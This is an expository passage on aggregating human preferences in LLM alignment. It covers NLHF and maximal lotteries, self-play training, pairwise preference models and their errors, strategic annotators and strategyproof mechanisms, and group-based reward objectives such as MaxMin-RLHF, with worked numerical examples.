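Majority preferences can form a cycle, with one majority preferring response A to B, another B to C, and another C to A. No reward model can match all three, because it ranks responses by a single score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose a method, NLHF, that doesn't use scores. It learns how likely people are to prefer one response to another, then trains a policy that no other policy beats on average.

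The developer first trains a pairwise preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses, y and z, and estimates P(y, z), the share of people who prefer y. Munos and colleagues suggest instructing a language model to pick the better of two answers and then training it to predict human comparisons. With enough data, the model's estimate of P(y, z) depends only on how people choose between y and z, unlike a Bradley–Terry reward.

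### The game and its equilibrium

In the game, two players each choose a policy, and each policy answers the same prompt. A player's payoff is the majority margin of their response over the other player's. Since one player's gain is the other's loss and both face the same choices, neither can expect to come out ahead if both play well. An equilibrium policy p therefore satisfies

average margin of p over q ≥ 0, for every policy q

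A distribution with this property is a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn, who published on it in 1984. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that NLHF without a drift penalty produces a maximal lottery. The result still holds when people are indifferent between two responses, if they choose between them at random. If they tend to pick whichever response they read first, the developer has to randomise the order of the responses.

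Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 65% prefer C to A. People with consistent rankings can produce this cycle:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35% | A, B, C |
| 25% | B, C, A |
| 20% | C, A, B |
| 20% | C, B, A |

The margins are 10 points for A over B, 20 for B over C and 30 for C over A. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that the policy gives to A, B and C. At the equilibrium, a rival who always gives the same response breaks even:

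rival answers A: 0.10b − 0.30c = 0

rival answers B: 0.20c − 0.10a = 0

rival answers C: 0.30a − 0.20b = 0

The first equation gives b = 3c and the second gives a = 2c. Since the probabilities add to 1, the policy answers A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. These values also satisfy the third equation. As a check, the next table adds up the comparisons the policy wins.

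| Rival always answers | Wins from answering A | Wins from answering B | Wins from answering C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% × 1/3 | 45% × 1/2 | 65% × 1/6 | 50% |
| B | 55% × 1/3 | 50% × 1/2 | 40% × 1/6 | 50% |
| C | 35% × 1/3 | 60% × 1/2 | 50% × 1/6 | 50% |

A rival who mixes the three responses also wins exactly half the time, so nothing beats this policy.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the same people's choices gives a different result. It ties B with C and puts A last, because B and C each win 52.5% of their comparisons with the other two responses and A wins 45%. Without a drift penalty, a policy trained by RLHF on this fit would never answer A. If it split its answers evenly between B and C, a policy that always answered B would beat it 55% of the time.

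### When one response gets all the probability

If one answer is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy of this game always gives that answer. This policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, and any policy that sometimes gives a different answer loses to it. With the five colour voters, NLHF therefore always answers blue.

Liu and colleagues prove that the reverse also holds. If no two responses are tied and the drift penalty is negligible, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. Without one, every response y loses to some response z, so a rival could beat a policy that always gave y by always giving z. The policy has to mix at least three responses, because if it mixed only two, a rival would win by always giving whichever one beats the other.

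When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, even if the responses below it form a cycle. In general, the equilibrium stays within the Smith set, the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside the group, but it may not use the whole set. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, A, B and C form a cycle with majorities of two thirds. D beats A by the same majority and loses to B and C. All four belong to the Smith set, but the policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D. This mixture beats D 56% of the time.

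Removing a response that the equilibrium never uses leaves the equilibrium unchanged, so the five colour voters get blue with or without green. But removing a response that the policy does use can change the relative probabilities of the others. Removing A from the 55/60/65 example gives B all the probability, because B beats C. Halpern and colleagues add that exact duplicates don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-duplicates can, however close they are to the original.

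### What the drift penalty changes

Developers penalise drift from the reference policy in this game too. Each player's payoff becomes their win rate minus λ times their policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Against a fixed opponent, this is the training problem from the first section with a win rate in place of the reward. The equilibrium policy therefore satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/λ) / Z

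where w(y) is the win rate of y against responses drawn from π itself.

This formula shows how closely NLHF resembles RLHF. If the opponent were a fixed pool of responses, w(y) would be the Borda score of y against that pool, but in NLHF the opponent changes with the policy. When the policy gives all three colours equally often, red has the highest win rate. As the policy shifts towards red, blue's win rate rises towards 60%, so training moves towards blue.

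The next table gives the equilibrium for both examples when the reference policy gives three responses equal probability.

| λ | A | B | C | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5% | 41.6% | 32.9% | 30.6% | 64.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.01 | 29.9% | 51.6% | 18.5% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| No penalty | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A win rate is always between 0 and 1, so with λ = 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A given λ therefore restrains NLHF more than it restrains RLHF, where rewards have no upper limit.

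The penalty also guarantees a unique equilibrium. But it weakens the claim that no rival wins, because a policy further from the reference may still beat the trained one. NLHF's welfare guarantee has the same limit.

### Approaching the equilibrium by self-play

When there are only a handful of possible responses, a computer can find the equilibrium by linear programming. A language model has far too many possible responses to list, so training has to sample them and improve the policy in steps.

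Repeatedly training the best reply to the current policy can lead to a cycle. In the 55/60/65 example, the best reply to always answering A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Mirror descent takes smaller steps. At each step, it multiplies the probability of every response y by exp(η · w(y)), where η sets the step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Without a drift penalty, the policies may still circle the equilibrium, and only their average over training approaches it. To use that average, the developer would have to store every past policy and choose one at random for each answer.

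Nash-MD, introduced by Munos and colleagues, trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy, so it doesn't need to store old policies. For each prompt, it samples one response from the current policy and one from the blend. The pairwise preference model estimates the probability that people would prefer the current policy's response, and the algorithm uses this probability as that response's reward. A reinforcement learning step then updates the current policy, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy.

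The blend is geometric, which means that it gives response y a probability proportional to

π(y)^(1−α) · π_ref(y)^α

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the penalised equilibrium if the algorithm can adjust each response's probability separately. Sampling complete responses from a geometric blend is hard in practice, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) points out, so developers have to approximate it. Munos and colleagues also tried an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

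Self-play preference optimisation (SPO), from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), uses a single policy for both players, which is possible because the game is the same for both. The method samples several responses to a prompt, compares them with one another, and rewards each response with the share of comparisons it wins. Reinforcement learning then updates the policy using these rewards.

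Later work gives stronger guarantees for the final policy. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) combines mirror descent with a drift penalty and proves that the latest policy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of steps. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves that even full best replies converge quickly when a suitable measure of the payoffs is small enough. Similarly, in the 55/60/65 example, repeated best replies converge with λ = 0.1 but not with λ = 0.01.

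Many of these proofs treat the policy as a table of probabilities, whereas a neural network can't change one response's probability without affecting others. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) partly addresses this by proving that the final policy of a self-play method called online IPO converges with high probability when shared parameters determine the policy. The objection that only averages converge is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, at least for training with a drift penalty.

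### A cheaper model of pairwise preferences

A pairwise preference model takes a lot of compute when training compares many responses. Eight responses to a prompt need only eight scores from a reward model, but they form 28 pairs, and 64 responses form 2,016. The preference model's estimate may also depend on which response comes first in the input.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a general preference model that addresses both problems. It reads each response once and represents it as a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response y gets two numbers, a(y) and b(y), and

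log-odds of y over z = a(y) · b(z) − b(y) · a(z)

Swapping y and z only changes the sign, so the two estimates always add up to 100%. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a(y) − a(z), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

The second number lets the model represent cycles. We can plot each response as a point, with its two numbers as coordinates. If two points are equally far from the origin, the first beats the second when the anticlockwise turn from the first to the second is less than half a circle. Three points spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1 around the origin therefore form a cycle, in which each response beats the next with a majority of about 70%. Two numbers per response are enough to represent any pattern of preferences among three responses, and longer lists of numbers can represent any pattern among more.

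The paper pairs this model with a training method called general preference optimisation (GPO). For each prompt, GPO samples several responses from the current policy and calculates each one's average log-odds against the whole sample. It then adjusts the policy so that the change in each response's log probability matches its average log-odds times a step size. The convergence proof covers the average of all the policies, not the last one.

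GPO uses the log-odds of winning as the payoff instead of the win rate, which gives more weight to near-unanimous preferences. This has little effect when majorities are modest. In the 55/60/65 example, the equilibrium becomes 33% A, 51% B and 16% C.

### Tests on colours and chatbots

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether self-play finds the equilibrium in practice. They simulated voters with known preferences among three colours and generated 2,048 comparisons for each experiment. They then trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, with either standard RLHF or SPO.

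| Simulated voters | Standard RLHF | Self-play (SPO) |
|---|---|---|
| The five colour voters | Red almost every time | Blue almost every time |
| The same voters without green | Blue almost every time | Blue almost every time |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | One arbitrary colour | Each colour about 33% of the time |

Both methods behaved as the theory predicts. But the experiment used only one prompt and three one-word answers, so it could not show whether self-play gets close to an equilibrium for open questions, which have countless possible answers.

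In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, the general preference model learned artificially constructed cycles perfectly, while Bradley–Terry models got 50% to 63% of the comparisons right. The results on ordinary text are less clear. On RewardBench, the general model scored 82.3 and the Bradley–Terry model 74.9 when built on a model with 2 billion parameters, but with 8 billion parameters the scores were 91.9 and 90.6. The researchers tried several list lengths for the general model on the benchmark and these are its best scores, so the comparison slightly favours it.

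The researchers also used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. GPT-4-turbo compared the chatbot's answers with its own on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The chatbot won 23.3% of these comparisons before this training. The next table gives the results after three rounds of GPO. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Model supplying the preferences | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
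|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.2% |
| General preference model, 2 billion | 48.3% | 37.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, 8 billion parameters | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| General preference model, 8 billion | 41.5% | 39.0% |

Chatbots trained with the general preference model had a higher plain win rate in all twelve comparisons across training methods, model sizes and rounds, but a lower length-controlled win rate in ten of them. Their answers were always longer, by up to 65%, so much of the apparent gain may come from length. The comparisons also test the preference model more than the game, since both chatbots in each one went through the same training procedure.

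Using an AI judge limits what such results can show. Munos and colleagues also used one, PaLM 2, to compare NLHF with RLHF on summaries of online posts. The main argument for NLHF is that it serves a divided population better, but a win rate from a single judge can't test this because it measures how well a policy suits that judge. A proper test would require many people to judge the same answers, with enough judgments from each to show who gains and who loses.

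Cost is a less serious objection, since NVIDIA already trained part of Nemotron 3 Ultra with a judge that compares pairs.

### Errors in the pairwise model

All the guarantees so far assume that the pairwise model is accurate. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove that a Condorcet winner still gets all the probability when training uses a distorted version of the true vote shares, as long as the model has the direction of every majority right and treats identical responses as tied. For example, the model can estimate a 60% majority as 90% without changing this result.

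But a mistake about the direction can completely change the equilibrium. If the model estimates that red beats blue by 51% to 49% among the colour voters, red becomes the apparent Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium switches from always blue to always red. The closest contests are the easiest to get wrong, and without a drift penalty the policy doesn't show how close they were.

When there is no Condorcet winner, the policy should stay within the Smith set. Shi and colleagues show that this also requires a smoothly distorted model's estimates for the two orders of a pair to add up to 100%. They note that several pairwise models in use don't guarantee this.

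This failure can lead the trained policy to always give a response that loses a majority vote to every alternative. Suppose majorities of two thirds prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and D loses to each of them by 45% to 55%. The model's estimates for D are accurate. Within the cycle, it gives the favoured response a 60% chance of winning when that response comes first, but gives the other response only 20% when that one comes first. Against an opponent who plays A, B and C equally often, each of the three gets an average of (50 + 60 + 20)/3, or 43%, while D gets 45%. D also gets at least 45% against every other opponent, so it has the best worst case, and the trained policy always answers D.

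Developers can prevent this by running the model on both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the computation. The general preference model is designed so that the problem cannot arise.

### Random answers and minority views

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixed equilibrium reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer does, and that it is more stable. In their example of a near-symmetric cycle, a tiny change in the population makes RLHF switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely move.

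But this stability depends on a cycle. With only two responses, NLHF without a drift penalty always gives A when 51% of people prefer A and always gives B when only 49% do. Even a mixed equilibrium doesn't divide the output according to support, because the probability of a response depends on the margins among its rivals, not on how many people like it best. In the 55/60/65 example, C is the first choice of 40% of people, more than any other response, but the policy gives it only a sixth of the time.

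A developer might instead want the policy to give each response with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the response's Bradley–Terry reward. With two responses, these probabilities would match their shares of the vote. Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth payoff based only on pairwise preferences can make this policy the unique equilibrium in every case. A drift penalty keeps some variety in the output, but by keeping the policy close to the reference policy, whatever people prefer.

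Randomising also suits some questions better than others. Naming a different colour each time does little harm when people disagree about which is best. But if they disagree about whether a medical treatment is worth its risks, two patients with the same question could get opposite advice, and so could one patient who asks twice. The lottery is fair only before the draw, because whichever answer the policy draws from a cycle, a majority would have preferred some other answer. On contested questions, an answer that sets out the main positions might beat every one-sided answer and become the Condorcet winner, in which case the policy would not need to randomise.

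### Whether the game is worth playing

Randomisation matters only if there is no Condorcet winner, and there is little evidence so far that real preferences often form cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows, but their proof relies on the same strong assumptions as their theorem on cycles.

The stronger argument for NLHF is that it follows majorities instead of Borda scores, so it can give a different answer from RLHF even when there is no cycle. This happens with the five colour voters, where NLHF gives blue and RLHF does not. Fitting an ordinary reward model to majority labels would also give blue, but getting those labels requires many judgments of each pair. A pairwise preference model can estimate vote shares from single judgments by generalising across similar pairs.

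Following majorities is a drawback when the minority has more at stake. In the Pell Grant example, a model trained with NLHF without a drift penalty would never mention the grant, even to the students who need it.

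## When annotators answer strategically

All the methods so far assume that people report their true preferences. But an annotator who cares how the trained model behaves can sometimes get a model they prefer by lying. This is a different problem from answers given carelessly or without a settled preference, because a strategic annotator knows what they want and picks the false answer most likely to achieve it.

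In the five-person example, honest answers give red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2 under the Borda count. Suppose two of the three people who prefer blue falsely rank red last. Red falls to 5, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6.

These two people both want blue, and each tells one lie by choosing green over red. The lie lowers the score of red, blue's main rival. If the reference policy gives the three colours equal probability and λ = 0.1, the trained policy answers blue 4% of the time when everyone is honest, 50% when one person lies and 93% when both do. They don't need to coordinate, because each lie raises blue's share on its own.

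The incentive to lie is weaker when training optimises less strongly. With λ = 1, the two lies raise blue only from 38% to 43%, while green rises from 11% to 25%. If blue is worth 1 to the liars and green 0, they gain only if red is worth less than about 0.26.

Lying can also backfire. Suppose all three blue supporters rank red last, and the two red supporters, expecting this, rank green first to stop blue. Green then wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and red's 2, although all five people prefer red to green.

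### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship if it meets three conditions:

- It picks a single winner, without using chance.
- It accepts every combination of rankings.
- At least three different options can win.

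The theorem guarantees that some combination of rankings gives someone a reason to lie, but it doesn't establish how common such combinations are or how easily people can recognise them.

With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof. Restricting the possible preferences also helps. In the earlier example, five people want answers of 50, 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. If the developer uses the average, 210 words, the person who wants 300 can get exactly that by claiming to want 750. If the developer uses the median, 200 words, that person can't gain, because any claim above 200 leaves the median unchanged and any claim below 200 lowers it. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) start from this contrast in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* and ask whether the median is the most accurate way to estimate a population average without giving people a reason to lie.

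Letting a language model choose its response partly by chance doesn't allow many more strategyproof rules. A randomised rule is strategyproof if nobody can raise their expected utility by misreporting. Gibbard showed in 1977 that any such rule based on rankings is a lottery over rules in which one person's ranking settles the result and rules in which only two fixed options can ever win. If there are at least three responses and the rule must choose any response that everyone ranks first, the only possibility is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws one person at random and gives the response that person likes best.

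For the colour voters, random dictatorship picks blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only if the developer draws it, in which case an honest report gets them their favourite. NLHF without a drift penalty isn't a random dictatorship, so voters in some populations can manipulate it. These five voters can't, because the three blue supporters already get their favourite and the other two already rank blue last.

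### How much damage one annotator can do

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a model in which each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Annotators may adopt false weights and answer all their comparisons as a Bradley–Terry chooser with those weights would. The developer knows which annotator gave each answer and wants the policy with the highest average utility.

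Suppose response A scores 1/2 on accuracy and 1/2 on brevity, while response B scores 3/4 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. One annotator cares only about accuracy and another only about brevity. A has a total utility of 1 and B has 3/4, so a developer who maximizes total utility picks A. If the first annotator pretends to dislike brevity as much as they like accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 1/2 while B's stays at 3/4, and the developer picks B. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to help whoever is worst off.

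One annotator's lie can reduce total welfare by far more than that annotator gains. Suppose many annotators get real value from option A, and one gets a little value from option B. If B also has a feature that nobody cares about, that one annotator can pretend to care about it more than all the others combined care about A. The developer then picks B, and nearly all the possible welfare is lost.

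This attack works on methods that estimate each person's weights separately and then add them up. These methods infer strong preferences from consistent choices, so an annotator can exaggerate a preference by answering with perfect consistency. Pooled training limits this exaggeration because each comparison counts once, however strong a preference the annotator claims. The colour voters can still manipulate pooled training, though.

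Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method delivers, in the worst case, no more than about 1/k of the best achievable average utility. Suppose each of 100 annotators has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and they all value one compromise response at 0.99. Choosing the compromise gives an average utility of 0.99, while choosing any one person's favourite gives 0.01. A rule that can only choose between two fixed responses won't help either, because with many possible compromises it will usually miss the right one. A developer can find the compromise only if people say they like it, and each of them might do better by denying it.

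### A learner based on medians

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that tolerates a small incentive to lie. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. Fit each annotator's weights separately, using only that person's comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators. The margins of error turn this into a range of possible medians.
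4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians in that range.

Using the median keeps annotators from gaining by exaggerating here, as it does with answer length. The proof also assumes that the policy can raise or lower each feature independently, so that only the sign of each median matters. This assumption rules out trade-offs such as the one between accuracy and brevity in the example above.

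Some incentive to lie remains because estimation errors can put a median on the wrong side of zero. The possible gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per annotator, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The method's shortfall in average utility is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

ignoring logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. More annotators shrink the first term but enlarge the second. If the developer doubles the number of annotators, each one must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term steady, which means eight times as many in total. The bound still holds if annotators exaggerate without reversing the sign of any weight.

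The first term relies on the median weight approaching the average weight as the number of annotators grows. That happens when weights are spread symmetrically, but the proof assumes only that extreme weights are rare, which doesn't guarantee it. In the Pell Grant example, the median customer slightly prefers answers that don't mention the grant, however many customers the company asks. A model trained with this method would therefore never mention it, although mentioning it would raise average utility.

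### Drawing a person at random

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) set estimation errors aside and ask which rules are strategyproof when people report their weights directly. In their model, the AI system answers a series of questions, each with two possible responses, and each person's welfare adds up across the questions.

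The developer can then hold a separate vote on each question, using majority rule or any other rule that respects unanimity and never counts a vote for a response against it. Lying about a question can only make its result worse for the liar and doesn't affect the other questions. This is consistent with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because additive welfare rules out many rankings of the overall outcomes. But if a chatbot has to choose among three colours, separate votes on each pair may not produce a single winner.

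The paper's main example is random dictatorship, in which a developer trains one model per person and draws one of them at random to answer each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare, or as close to it as the developer likes, because randomness in the model's answers can replace the random draw.

Ordinary pooled training gives everyone the welfare they would get from a random dictatorship if annotators never waver, each supplies the same share of the answers to every question, the comparisons match the questions the system will face, and the model answers at the rates its fitted reward predicts. Annotators then do best by answering honestly. At the fit, predicted wins equal observed wins, so a blue supporter who falsely picks green over red moves a win from red to green, which they like less. The same lie helps them when training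 pushes the policy towards the top-scoring response, so in that case the incentive to lie comes from the optimisation that follows the fit.

Random dictatorship ignores how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, it would mention the grant 20% of the time and achieve only a fifth of the available gain in average utility. The loss can be arbitrarily large when a few people have very strong preferences and most people have weak opposing ones.

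The loss was limited in four datasets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in strength. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data would still have been better off with a model that chose at random.

### Charging for influence

Payments offer another way around the theorem. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues apply them to organisations that share one model, such as hospitals with different specialisms. Each organisation reports a reward model and how many members it has. The provider trains the policy that maximises total reported reward minus a drift penalty.

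Without payments, honesty is rarely a group's best strategy. A hospital that sees some merit in every response can shift the policy towards the responses it prefers by claiming that its least favourite is worthless.

The proposed payment extends the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each group pays for the loss that its participation causes the others. Suppose A is worth $6,000 more than B to one department, and B is worth $4,000 more than A to another. If both are honest, the provider picks A and charges the first department $4,000. If the second department claims that B is worth $10,000 more, the provider picks B and charges that department $6,000 for a gain of $4,000. Each group's benefit after payment equals the total benefit to all groups minus an amount the group can't influence, so it does best when the provider maximises the true total.

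To calculate the exact payments, the provider has to train one extra model for each group, leaving that group out. It can save work by reusing checkpoints from the main training run, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty. Shorter extra runs preserve the guarantee, though some payments may become negative.

The researchers tested the mechanism with Llama-2 7B, choosing among a limited set of blended models. In one test, one group valued harmlessness and the other humour. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or by misreporting its reward to play down what the other group wanted. With payments, honest reporting was the best strategy in every case they tried.

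The method works only for objectives that add up benefits across groups, so it can't be used when the goal is to help the worst-off group. It also assumes that groups can put a monetary value on a better model. A hospital may be able to do that, but a developer could not realistically charge crowd workers for disagreeing with each other.

### Rewarding honesty when there is no answer key

Developers can pay annotators more for good answers, but most comparisons have no known right answer. Peer prediction instead scores annotators by comparing their answers with those of others. The simplest version pays a bonus when two annotators agree. Someone who knows that 80% of people prefer response A earns more by choosing A, even if they prefer B. Two annotators who both always pick the first response without reading it also earn the full bonus.

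A better version takes how often the two annotators agree on shared questions and subtracts how often they agree on unrelated ones. Suppose two annotators each pick the better response 80% of the time, and the better response is equally likely to come first or second. They agree on 68% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones, for a score of 18 points. Two annotators who always pick the first response agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero.

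This works if people disagree only because of mistakes. Suppose the same 20% of annotators disagree with everyone else on every question. An honest member of that minority agrees with a random annotator on about 20% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones, and so scores −30. They would score +30 by voting with the majority. A payment meant to encourage honesty could therefore remove the disagreement the developer wanted to measure.

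Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, argue that mechanisms should resist lying and also ensure that the rewards people actually receive are fair. They test mechanisms for both properties with simulated agents and real data.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) uses another check for carelessness. Two models, one known to be better, answer the same prompt, and the user's choice between them indicates how reliable that user is. The developer can then give unreliable users less weight. But a strategic user could pass this check by answering the obvious pairs honestly and lying only about the contested ones. Bonuses have a similar weakness, because someone who cares enough about the model's behaviour will give up the bonus to influence it.

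### How real the threat is

The evidence that paid annotators try to steer models is theoretical. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but bases this on the incentive that *Distributional Preference Learning* derived from the Borda result. Most paid annotators have little stake in the model's answers and don't know how others voted. The blue supporters had to know that red was their main rival, but a crowd worker comparing two responses to an unfamiliar prompt usually has no such information. The risk is probably higher when a developer recruits people because they have a stake in the answers, such as campaigners asked to judge political ones.

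Open voting sites are easier to manipulate because voters choose how often to vote. If honest votes favour one response by 550 to 450, a hundred added votes for the other would produce a tie. Companies also have a commercial interest in their models' rankings.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found, in an offline simulation of Chatbot Arena, that roughly a thousand dishonest votes could change a model's place in the rankings if the site lacked adequate defences. The site already had bot protection and limits on voting rates, and its operators were adding further checks. The simulation is good evidence that manipulation was feasible, but the operators knew of no real attempts when the paper appeared that January.

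Product feedback, such as a user's choice between two chatbot answers, has features of both. Users care about the answers and nobody vets the users, but one person's feedback has little effect on a model trained on feedback from millions. *Users as Annotators* mainly studies the quality of such feedback and does not measure deliberate steering. A coordinated group could have more influence, especially on a topic that few other users ask about. Users have little incentive to lie if their feedback changes only the answers they themselves receive.

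## Group, ensemble and personal reward models

A policy trained on one shared reward can drop an answer that nearly half of its users prefer. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer B. The fitted rewards differ by log(51/49), or only 0.04. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the trained policy's odds of A over B are

(51/49)^(1/λ)

The table shows how often the trained policy answers A as the penalty weight λ falls.

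| People who prefer A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Developers typically set λ between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). A more accurate reward model wouldn't help, because the one in this example already matches the vote shares exactly. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences, preference collapse.

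The reference policy can also cause collapse. Suppose 70% of people prefer B, but the reference policy answers A 99 times as often as B. Even with λ = 1, the trained policy answers B only 2.3% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two language models, the reference model often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since each added word makes a text less probable.

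The drift penalty does two jobs: it encourages varied output and keeps the policy close to the reference policy. Slocum and colleagues give the first job its own weight, α, and keep λ for the second. The best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(λ/α) · exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α = λ gives standard RLHF. With α = 1 and an even reference policy, an 80–20 split in people's preferences produces the same split in the output. In practice, the method worked best between these settings, because quality fell when α was high. Noise may be one reason, since annotators disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the training data and a policy that reproduces their vote shares also reproduces their mistakes.

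Xiao and colleagues replaced the drift penalty with a reward for variety alone. One model's output became so unnatural that its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, rose from about 7 to over 2,300. They then applied the change only to responses that were plausible under the reference policy. The restricted version reduced the mismatch between the policy and the reward by 29% in one model and 41% in another.

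A proportional policy satisfies fewer requests than one that always gives the majority's answer. With an 80–20 split, the majority policy satisfies 80% of requests, while the proportional policy satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. To do better for both groups, the developer has to find an answer that both like or learn who is asking.

### Group rewards

MaxMin-RLHF, from Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, looks for an answer that serves every group tolerably well. It fits a separate reward model for each group, then trains a single policy to maximise

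the lowest of the groups' average rewards − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The developer chooses the number of groups. The method then alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains all their choices and refitting each group's model to its members' comparisons. Suppose an annotator picks the shorter response in four comparisons out of five. A model that gives shorter responses an 80% chance of winning assigns these choices a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or 8.2%. A model that gives them a 30% chance assigns only 0.6%, so the annotator joins the first model's group. At each step of policy training, the method updates the policy to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

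The choice of objective matters as much as the groups. Suppose each of the five colour voters values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, and the three blue voters value red at 0.2. The table compares three objectives, ignoring the drift penalty. Green does not win under any of them, because everyone prefers red to it.

| What the policy maximises | Answers red | Answers blue | Utility of each red voter | Utility of each blue voter | Average |
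|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Utility of the worst-off group | 56% | 44% | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Product of all five utilities | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Maximising the average abandons the red voters. The product never does, because it falls to zero if anyone gets nothing.

The worst-off objective does not depend on group size. If red voters made up only 2% of the population, the answer under it would still be red 56% of the time, compared with 2.5% under the product objective. People who think a small group should have a small influence will prefer the product objective, while those who think nobody should do badly just because few people share their tastes will prefer the worst-off objective.

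The objectives also respond differently to the scale of people's utilities. If the red voters' utilities were all ten times as large, maximising the average would now mean always answering red. The worst-off objective would cut red to 9% of answers, because the red voters would need much less of it to be as well off as the other voters. Maximising the product would still mean answering red half the time.

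Comparisons fix neither the zero point nor the scale of a group's rewards, as earlier sections showed, and this is a serious problem for MaxMin-RLHF. Adding an arbitrary constant to one group's rewards can make that group look better off and shift the policy towards another. Measuring each group's gain over the reference policy would remove the constant, but the scale would still depend on how reliably each group chooses.

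Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 playing annotators from two groups with different tastes. They first showed how a single reward model fails as one group shrinks:

| Larger group : smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 : 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 : 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 : 1 | 72% | 42% |

With equal groups, MaxMin-RLHF had sorted every user correctly after four rounds. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained model. In all six comparisons, MaxMin-RLHF's win rate was 1 to 8 percentage points higher than that of a single reward fitted to equal groups. Each comparison used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain any one of these differences, though probably not all six.

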